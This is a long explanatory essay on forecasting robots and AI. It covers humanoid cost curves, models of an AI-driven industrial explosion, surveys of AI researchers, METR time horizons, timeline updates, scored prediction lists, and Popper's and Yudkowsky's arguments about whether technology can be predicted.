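Nobody yet knows which row fits humanoids. TechRadar's *Humanoid robots are about to become the new smartphones of our lives* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that unit costs fell by more than 40% between 2022 and 2024. That is about 16% per doubling if the total number built doubled three times in those years, or 23% if it doubled twice. Early savings may also be unusually easy, because a company can replace parts it once made by hand with parts from a catalogue. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China in 2030, $15 billion for 446,000 robots, implies an average price of about $34,000.

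Lower prices attract more buyers, which raises production and lowers prices again. This loop has made solar panels and batteries cheap, but it can stall.

Suppliers have to grow as fast as the robot makers. A humanoid with 29 joints, like Unitree's G1, needs 29 actuators, the motor-and-gear units that move the joints. At 50,000 robots a year, that is about 1.5 million actuators, and at 100 million it is 2.9 billion. A shortage of one kind of bearing would be enough to delay finished robots. Battery supply is less of a problem. If each robot carried 2 kilowatt-hours, 100 million of them would need about as much battery capacity as three million electric cars. But a robot can't simply carry a bigger battery to run longer, because the extra weight makes its motors use more power.

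A robot that is cheap to build can still be expensive to repair. If an $11,000 robot needs a $300 repair every week, its owner spends $15,600 a year on repairs, more than the robot cost. Halving the purchase price again would then save less than halving the number of breakdowns. AGIBOT said in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that building a working prototype, designing it for mass production and maintaining it for years are "entirely separate challenges".

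Demand could also run out before prices fall far enough. Theme parks and research laboratories will not buy millions of robots, so factories, shops and homes would have to start buying while the robots are still fairly expensive. Agility has built a plant that can make 10,000 robots a year, ten times the number in those first contracts. Black calls that output a stretch goal, as American companies have recently installed an average of only about 37,000 industrial robots of all kinds a year.

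Governments can also split the market. Black notes that the US Federal Communications Commission has added Chinese robots to its import ban list. The ban gives American makers some protection, but American buyers lose access to the companies that make nearly all the world's humanoids. If other countries do the same, each group of makers will build fewer robots, and its costs will fall more slowly.

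### Lunch on wheels

Lee's favourite cautionary example is a delivery robot that already worked. Six years before his debate with Cotra, he went to George Mason University in Virginia to see robots made by a company called Starship, which were boxes on wheels that carried people's lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. He wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere.

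Lee cannot say exactly why, since he doesn't think the hardware needed any breakthrough. He suspects that making the robots more reliable and easier to repair took a lot of engineering, that people still had to maintain them, and that each delivery earned little. A company can easily lose money under these conditions. If each robot makes 15 deliveries a day and the company keeps $2 from each delivery, a technician who costs $200 a day has to look after at least seven robots before any money goes towards the robots themselves.

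Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, thought that automating a chip factory would be much more profitable than delivering lunch. That is a good reason not to expect every robot to follow Starship's pace. Lee was less sure, because the workers may not be what limits a chip factory's output. But a robot that could do many jobs would also have more possible buyers than a delivery robot, which can do only one low-paid job, and this weakens his comparison.

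Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. His estimate is fairly close to the middle rows of the growth table. The larger disagreement is over when to start counting. Lee thinks no such prototype exists yet, so he does not count the humanoids that factories ship today, however fast their numbers grow. Cotra said they were arguing partly because they could not agree on whether a trend had begun.

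### The industrial explosion

These estimates assume that people design the robots and run the factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes what might happen if AI took over that work. Robots and factories would make more robots and factories, in a physical version of the loop in which AI improves AI.

Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. *The industrial explosion* estimates that this could make each worker about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive, while twice as many people did manual work. Together, these would multiply physical output by 12, which they round to 10, before any new robots are added. In the second stage, robot factories run without people. In the third, nanotechnology replaces conventional machines.

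The speed of the second stage depends on how long machines take to double their own number. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates this from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It calculates that if machines did all the labour, physical output would double roughly every year, instead of every few decades as it does now. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview about such calculations, gives about the same figure even with heavy regulation. It also presents the case that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, and that competition would make it difficult for anyone to hold growth back.

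Humanoid production has just tripled, which outpaces the yearly doubling estimated for the industrial explosion. But humanoid makers are tiny and can buy steel, chips and electricity from industries thousands of times their size, while the estimate is for all of those industries growing together.

The obvious objection is that factories take a long time to build. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a set of machines can make a copies of itself each year, that each copy starts work L years after the others began it, and that a fraction w of the machines wears out each year. Steady growth at a rate g then has to satisfy

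g = a × exp(−gL) − w

because the machines that start work today come from the smaller number that existed L years ago. With one copy a year and no wear, the doubling time (ln 2 / g) is as follows.

| Construction time | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| 1 year | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 1.6 years |
| 5 years | 2.6 years |

Slow construction therefore delays an industrial explosion but does not prevent it. Wear, like that in the elbow of Lee's robot, is a bigger obstacle than a factory that takes five years to finish. If the machines last only a year on average, w is 1 and the number of machines does not grow, however quickly they build new ones.

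Davidson and Hadshar accept that the physical loop would be slower than the one in software. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained it, but would need years to build millions of humanoids even with a perfect design. They also think that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, whereas robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. That range is wide enough to change the conclusion, because over eight years, doubling every year gives a 256-fold improvement and doubling every four years gives a fourfold one. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

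*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine objections to such growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds that most are probably not decisive. It finds explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but cautions against high confidence in it. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, is more sceptical that robots will soon be building more robots, and notes that most people can judge progress in robotics only from demonstration videos.

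Brooks's history and Forethought's argument conflict less than they seem to. The technologies Brooks describes spread slowly largely because people had to change their habits, wait for others to go first, and build and staff every factory. Machines that built and installed one another would avoid much of that delay, but none of his examples could do this, and robots cannot yet. The first few million robots will have to come from factories that people run, and most will need willing buyers. His history is therefore a better guide to how long it would take for robots to start building one another than to how fast they would multiply afterwards.

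## How forecasts of AI and robots are made, and how they have fared

Lee estimated that robots would take 10 to 20 years to spread, based on products that had spread slowly. AI Frontiers calculated its yearly doubling from economic tables. Other forecasters poll researchers, reward accurate guesses or extend past trends. Some of the dates they forecast have now passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

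### Expert judgment

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Early programs had proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and he expected other abilities to follow. By 1985 robots could weld cars but couldn't make a bed. In the late 1950s Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about 40.

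A forecast like this gives a date based on one person's knowledge of the field, without intermediate steps that others can check. Experts also know the problems they have solved much better than those they have not yet met. Simon could not have allowed for Moravec's paradox, because hardly anyone had yet tried to build a robot that could tidy a room.

Moravec showed more of his working. In *Mind Children* he estimated that matching the brain would take about 10 trillion calculations a second, and extended the trend in computer prices to find when people could afford that much. He expected it in a $10 million supercomputer by 2010 and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The hardware came early, since a $700 graphics card could do more than 10 trillion calculations a second by 2017, but nobody could make one think like a person. His forecasts for robots, in a 1999 book, were lizard-like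 minds by 2010, mouse-like by 2020, monkey-like by 2030 and human by 2040. The first two dates have passed without any agreed way to tell whether a robot is as clever as a mouse. (Brooks expects an AI with a mouse's continuous existence no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog no earlier than 2048.)

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' dates looked much like other people's. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year the forecaster was writing in. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern "moving horizon" bias, but warns that the dataset is limited. Predicting that something will happen in about 20 years is convenient for a forecaster, because that is soon enough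 to interest people but few will remember to check.

### Asking thousands of researchers

Polling many experts averages out their individual enthusiasms, but not the ones they share. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) traces the practice back to at least 1972, when Donald Michie polled people at a London lecture series. Most of them thought human-level AI was 50 or more years away. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040–2050. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), with 352 replies, began a series of polls of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate poll from 2019. The largest poll published in full, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), received 2,778 replies in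 October 2023.

| Year of poll | Date for even odds of human-level AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 2022 or later (most replies) | 50 or more |
| 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | About 27–37 |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The definitions and the people differ from row to row, but the polls from 2016, 2022 and 2023 used nearly the same questions. The predicted date hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 polls, then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Armstrong and Sotala's pattern would suggest instead that the date stays a fixed number of years ahead of each poll.

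Grace and colleagues asked almost the same question in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance only by 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Since jobs consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates should be about the same. The 2016 and 2022 polls produced a similar gap.

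Nobody knows why the two groups answered differently, but the occupations group, before answering, gave automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon may bring to mind difficulties that the words "every task" do not. Some people may have pictured physical work only when they read about jobs, or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. Also, only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

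The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the years by which success would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave the chance of success by certain years. For the tasks question, the first group forecast a 50% chance after 17 years and the second group after 34.

Combining these replies into one date takes more choices. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the year when the average curve crosses 50%, rather than the middle person's answer. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgment. These judgments probably affect the occupations date most. People who gave chances for fixed years usually gave no estimate for any year after 2073, 50 years ahead, so the 2116 date depends partly on how the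 fitted curves extend beyond their answers.

The replies about single tasks are easier to interpret. Researchers expected folding laundry to be feasible for machines within ten years and wiring a new house in 17, or about 2040. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. When they named jobs likely to be among the last to be automated, they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, and none of the five most common categories was a manual trade. They therefore expected nearly the opposite of Moravec's paradox.

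These single-task dates also suggest that the forecast for AI doing everything may rest on little analysis. That forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 polls. The expected dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both polls moved earlier by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later. The people polled may have changed their general impression of AI much more than their view of any particular task.

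The newest results don't show much more agreement. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute began reporting on in November 2025, surveys the same experts repeatedly. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

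### Tournaments and markets

Forecasting tournaments often measure accuracy with the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event probability p gets (1 − p)² points if it happens and p² if it doesn't, and the lowest total wins. If a Millennium solution happened, a panel member who had given it an 81% chance would score about 0.04, and one who had given it 30% would score 0.49. One question is weak evidence of skill, because events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often, but scores over hundreds of questions identify people who are reliably better than others. Researchers call the best of them superforecasters.

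Judging forecasters by their track records works well for elections and oil prices, where many forecasts can be checked within a year or two, but less well for the arrival of human-level AI, which will happen at most once. Someone with an excellent record on short-term questions may have no special skill at predicting that arrival. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts argued for months about the dangers of AI and still disagreed substantially at the end.

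In 2020, forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the arrival of human-level AI at about 2070. By early 2026, they put it at about 2033. The site needs a test that somebody can check, such as passing a list of exams. Sarma and colleagues think such tests make the forecast date earlier because they are easier to meet than most people's idea of human-level AI. In markets, where people bet money, prices for distant events are hard to interpret. At 5% interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in 20 years is worth 38 cents today, so a low price doesn't necessarily mean that traders think the event is unlikely.

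### METR's time horizon

Most AI tests are of little use for extending a trend because models soon score close to 100%. METR instead uses the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes.

METR collects tasks, mostly in software and research, and times skilled people on them or estimates how long they would take. It then runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve for how its success falls as tasks get longer. The usual form is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the task's length:

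chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply success falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for five hours. It may finish in ten minutes a job that takes a person five hours, or fail in ten minutes.

The success rate matters as much as the task length. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes has an 80% horizon of 80 minutes and a 99% horizon of about three minutes. A company that needs to leave the model's work unchecked will care more about the 99% horizon, but measuring it would take far more runs.

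METR's 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The long-run doubling time was the same, at 196 days, but recent growth looked faster.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time, 2025 tasks | Doubling time, 2026 tasks |
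|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the change came from the new set of tasks. On the new set, an early version of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% shorter than before and GPT-5's was 55% longer, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new set is better but says it probably measures something slightly different.

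A forecaster still has to choose which line to extend. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. From there, the three doubling times give these dates for longer horizons:

| Horizon | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | June 2027 | December 2026 | August 2026 |
| One working month (167 hours) | July 2028 | September 2027 | February 2027 |
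| One working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | December 2028 | December 2027 |

The starting point is uncertain as well. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a difference of about two doublings. The measurement becomes less precise for later models, because the newest models in January could already do nearly all of the 228 tasks in the set. Only 31 of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

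Even a precise horizon for one kind of work would be a poor guide to other kinds. In 2025 METR made rougher estimates from tests in other fields. In mathematics, science questions and programming, horizons doubled every two to six months. Models that worked by looking at a screen and clicking improved quickly too, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. The distance Tesla's driver-assistance software went before its driver had to step in doubled about every 20 months. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold.

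The driving figure is weak evidence about robots in general because it comes from owners' reports on one company's system. An hour of driving is also mostly the same few seconds repeated, whereas an hour of programming is often one long problem. The driving horizon measures how rarely something goes wrong.

### Models in which AI speeds up research

A straight line, even on a logarithmic graph, leaves out Good's loop. Researchers who want to include it have to model where progress comes from.

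In her 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, Cotra, like Moravec, estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to match the brain, but she treated the amount required as very uncertain and included the computing power needed to train a system as well as to run it. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and later versions with faster trends give dates nearer 2030. Cotra did not model in much detail how AI could speed up AI research. Davidson added this feedback loop in 2023, with AI doing a growing share of the research and so making more capable AI arrive sooner. Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, that the share of research AI can take over is similarly uncertain, and that nobody has systematically replicated either model.

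To see how the loop affects a forecast, suppose a milestone is a certain number of years away at the old pace of research, and AI has made research 1.7 times as fast. The pace may stay there, or it may double every year.

| Distance at the old pace | If the pace stays at 1.7 | If the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 21 months | 14 months |
| 6 years | 42 months | 21 months |
| 12 years | 85 months | 31 months |

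If the distance is four times what was estimated, the wait is four times as long without the loop but only about twice as long with it. People who believe in the loop can therefore be quite unsure how much remains to be discovered and still be fairly confident about the date. But their confidence depends on the pace continuing to double. If a shortage of chips or good ideas stopped the doubling, the waits in the middle column would apply instead.

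The best-known model of this kind belongs to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and its forecast dates have moved a good deal. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress that could be measured was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later update raised this to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecast dates for an AI that a leading company would keep over its human programmers if it had to choose. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

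One reason was faster measured progress. Another was that Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, cut the 80% time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. Under plain exponential growth with the four-month doubling time he was using, AI would reach the lower target about six months sooner, even without new measurements. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on the time horizon had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

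The largest shift came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, less than three months old, had given that less than a 4% chance. All of them now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. (The news site Defense One gave the mood a headline in Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*.)

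Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, and nearly all of them gave dates between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the methods share much of their evidence. Several start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own figures for how much of its work AI does, so an error about one company would affect most of them at once. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledged that they published in a hurry. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a group that was so surprised by November could be surprised again by March, in either direction.

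### Eighteen months of software

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed forecasts from the previous year and a half in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When a chief executive promised something in six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

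Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most people's and still missed.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecaster | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon of 3 hours | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
| $90 billion a year in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
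| $225 billion a year in revenue for the leading AI companies | Todd | Possibly too high |

The widest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 poll of over 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, later than in the 2023 poll. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem, found by its AI. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

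Todd blames two mistakes for many of his errors. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would fall about halfway back to its old rate. He also read test scores as if every percentage point were equally hard to gain. The odds of getting a question right roughly double when a score rises from 2% to 4%, just as they do when it rises from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise and expects another two points will therefore guess far too low.

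The misses are not independent pieces of evidence, because one change of pace explains so many of them. A forecaster who had predicted that change would have done very well on nearly every question. Todd also found that most forecasters, himself included, had been right not to expect large effects on economic output or employment by now. They expected AI to assist in 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, only a little below the actual 5.7%.

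A different choice of forecasts gives a different score. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks the most publicized claims. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. Five forecasts is a very small sample. The method also grades a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true, which is fair to someone who bet on the date but doesn't help someone deciding whether to prepare.

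### Brooks's list

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions, with dates, about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. Many readers thought him very pessimistic at the time. Eight years later, he concluded that the predictions had held up pretty well and that he had been "a little too optimistic".

The robots Brooks forecast are mostly late even by his own dates. He expected a laboratory demonstration of a robot that could deliver a parcel from a van to inside the front door no earlier than 2025, and working systems no earlier than 2028. By mid-2026 he had seen no plausible demonstration. He also expected a robot that could help old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, no earlier than 2028, and he says nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of these tasks. He had hoped that governments would pay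 for the research once they noticed how many people would soon need care.

Other physical technologies have been slow too. He thought electric cars would make up 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. He expected a company to be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, but of the two companies that have flown such tourists, one has paused its flights to work on a Moon lander and the other is building new vehicles.

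The form of most of these predictions favours a sceptic. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have a nearly perfect score today, but the forecasts would have been uninformative. Brooks's claim to have been too optimistic makes sense only if he also meant the dates as rough guesses of when things would happen. His "by" dates are a harder test because they can fail when progress is slow, and he has done worse on them. The space flights have missed their dates, and he says that his prediction of a major city banning human drivers from a large area by 2031 is in grave danger.

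He has been too pessimistic as well, about Falcon 9 launches and perhaps about Waymo's taxis. He puts the taxis under "hemming and hawing", his category for things that look like what he predicted but depend on hidden human help. By his strict definition of "driverless", his 2032 date still stands, but if the word means only that nobody sits at the wheel, the date was eight years too late. Both definitions are defensible, but a taxi driver planning a career would have needed a forecast based on the looser one.

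He has since accepted the looser meaning for one prediction, that such services would not reach 50 of America's 100 biggest cities before 2028, and now counts cars with remote helpers. In mid-2026 he expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of the year and did not think it could grow fivefold in 2027. It was already in 15 by November, so it would need to grow a little over threefold to reach 50. He will probably still be right, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

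### Software early, robots late?

Todd's and Brooks's lists suggest that people expect too little of software and too much of machines in the physical world. The researchers polled in 2023 fit this pattern. They expected AI to wire a house about ten years before it solved a famous problem in mathematics, but it solved the problem first.

The rule did not hold in earlier decades. Simon and many of the forecasters in Armstrong and Sotala's collection expected far too much of software. A forecaster in 1990 looking back on the previous 30 years would have concluded that AI always falls short of predictions.

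Todd and Brooks were also judging different things. Most of Todd's misses concern *ability*, the first time that any system manages something, while many of Brooks's predictions concern *spread*, the time when a product is on sale or in use in many places. Spread takes longer for software too. Separating the two makes the contrast weaker:

| | Recent record of forecasts |
|---|---|
| What software can do | Mostly too low, especially in mathematics and programming |
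| How far software has spread | Revenue higher than expected, use at work slightly higher, little effect on jobs or output, as expected |
| What robots can do | Care and parcel delivery behind Brooks's dates, but household "Olympic" events ahead of Holson's expectations |
| How far robots have spread | Self-driving cars far behind what executives promised, but humanoid sales in 2026 ahead of Morgan Stanley's forecast |

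The first row has the strongest support, though it covers only about 18 months and most of its misses have the same cause. The evidence on robots is mixed. Executives' promises about cars were partly sales talk, so their failure may be better evidence about executives than about machines. Robots can already fold shirts and towels but take several times as long as a person, so whether they have met the researchers' laundry forecast depends on how fast they have to fold.

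Robots will probably still arrive later than software of similar ability, because somebody has to build, ship and repair them. Forecasters can learn to allow for this delay, so they won't necessarily keep getting robots wrong, and some may already be allowing too much. If language models keep improving at controlling robot arms as they did in the autumn of 2026, robots' abilities could be the next to advance faster than forecast, while robot ownership continues to grow more slowly than forecast.

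## The argument that technology cannot be predicted

Some people conclude from this mixed record that nobody can forecast technology at all, so nobody can know when machines might become dangerous. The philosopher Karl Popper tried to prove something close to this by logic. Others rely on history, especially cases of famous experts who dismissed an invention shortly before it appeared.

### Popper's proof

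Popper was arguing against Marxists and others who believed that history follows laws towards a known end. *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his argument from the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history.

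The argument depends on the claim that the growth of knowledge cannot be predicted. Popper found this claim convincing in itself, because people cannot know today what they will discover only tomorrow. If somebody in 1957 had known exactly how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. He admitted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had developed one, which he published in 1982. It was meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. If he was right, even a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries.

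David Gordon objects, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, that Popper made his claim true by definition, because "future knowledge" means whatever people do not know yet. Gordon imagines a professor who tells a class that they will not know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers they don't know. This reasoning doesn't show that the exam contains any questions the class can't answer. Gordon would happily bet that unexpected discoveries will keep shaping history, but he bases this on past evidence, not logic.

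Even if Popper's argument works, it rules out less than it seems to. People cannot know the content of a discovery in advance, but they may know that somebody will probably make it, and roughly when. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. Popper wrote that he had ruled out prediction only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. New knowledge affects some parts of robotics much more than others. Whether a factory can triple its output of motors next year depends mostly on money and machine tools, while a robot hand as sensitive as a person's may need ideas that nobody has had yet.

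Popper also separated conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") from prophecies ("Y will happen"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, which is not true of human society. He warned against mistaking a trend for a law, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. METR's time horizon is such a trend. It has doubled every few months while companies spent more and more on AI, and it might not keep doubling if they ran short of money.

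### Rutherford, Szilard and the traffic light

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave an address in Leicester. According to Today in Science History, The Times reported the next day that he had said anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Hargittai's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account of what happened next. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, was thinking about the report as he walked in London one day that September. He stopped at a traffic light and had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction.

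The historian Lisa Jardine, in *A Point of View*, notes that Szilard told the story in two ways. In one, he had the idea on 12 September, as soon as he read the paper. In the other, he worried about the problem for weeks and solved it in early October. Jardine thinks October is more plausible, partly because Szilard had a heavy cold at the time of the lecture.

Rutherford's remark was also narrower than it sounds. *Advent calendar #23* (2011) says he was discussing a new accelerator that fired protons at atoms. A collision could release more energy than the proton had carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it produced. He was right about that method. The historian John Jenkin, whose work the post describes, argues that Rutherford privately saw other ways to release the energy and played them down because he feared a terrible new weapon. Science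 News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes him as afraid that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, this famous failed forecast did not reflect what Rutherford actually thought was possible.

Szilard's idea was that a neutron might hit an atom and release two more neutrons, each of which would do the same to another atom. After 80 rounds the number of atoms involved would be 2⁸⁰, about as many as in half a kilogram of uranium. But he did not know of any element that behaved like this. He applied for a patent in 1934, and some of the reactions he described in it, using light elements such as beryllium, would not have worked. The reaction he needed was fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, which chemists in Berlin discovered in late 1938. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, counts five years from the idea to the discovery of fission, nine to the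 first self-sustaining reaction and 12 to the bomb.

A physicist who said in September 1933 that atomic power was at least five years away would have been correct. Everything depended on the discovery of fission, and nobody could have known when that would happen. The bomb followed less than seven years after the discovery. Before then, Szilard had made a conditional prediction, the sort Popper allowed, that a chain reaction was possible if such an element existed.

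### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, quoted in Great Aviation Quotes, Wilbur Wright confessed that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew two years later, and he said the shock had made him refrain from all prediction ever since.

That is a good source for the story, but there are other versions. A Mississippi State University page quotes Wilbur recalling that he had predicted men would fly some day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Orville remembered the phrase as "Not within a thousand years". The exact figure is doubtful because these are all later recollections, and *Flying* dates one of Wilbur's to a decade afterwards.

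All the versions of Wilbur's remark date from the same low point. The brothers' glider had disappointed them, and they doubted they would ever resume their experiments. They had nevertheless broken the distance record for gliding, and Octave Chanute, an engineer who had watched the trials, assured them that nobody had ever obtained better results. He then invited Wilbur to address a society of engineers, and preparing the speech made Wilbur review all their work. His remark was therefore closer to a complaint than to a considered forecast, and Chanute had read the same evidence more hopefully. It was also partly a guess about what Wilbur himself would discover next, and Popper thought nobody could predict their own discoveries.

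### No fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky used the history of invention to warn that key technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, sometimes even to the scientists closest to the work. One reader replied that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

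Anecdotes about failed predictions can show that large surprises happen, but not how often. People retell the stories of Rutherford and Wright because the mistakes are embarrassing, and they rarely tell stories about experts who correctly said that something was 50 years away. Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would do all human work by 1985 was just as wrong, but it was too optimistic.

Yudkowsky's other argument does not depend on anecdotes about inventors. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody did anything, even when the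 smoke made them cough.

Yudkowsky concludes that the main use of a fire alarm is to let people leave without looking foolish, because everyone else has heard it too. In a passage that *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes, he says that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is. He thinks that there will be no equivalent of a fire alarm for AI, so people who plan to act when the danger becomes obvious may wait too long.

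Events since 2017 give this some support. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists achievements that people once proposed as signs that human-level AI was close, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, making art and driving cars. AI has now done all of these without any general agreement that human-level AI was about to arrive. The page gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm, provided people agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI reached that standard in 2025 without any such agreement.

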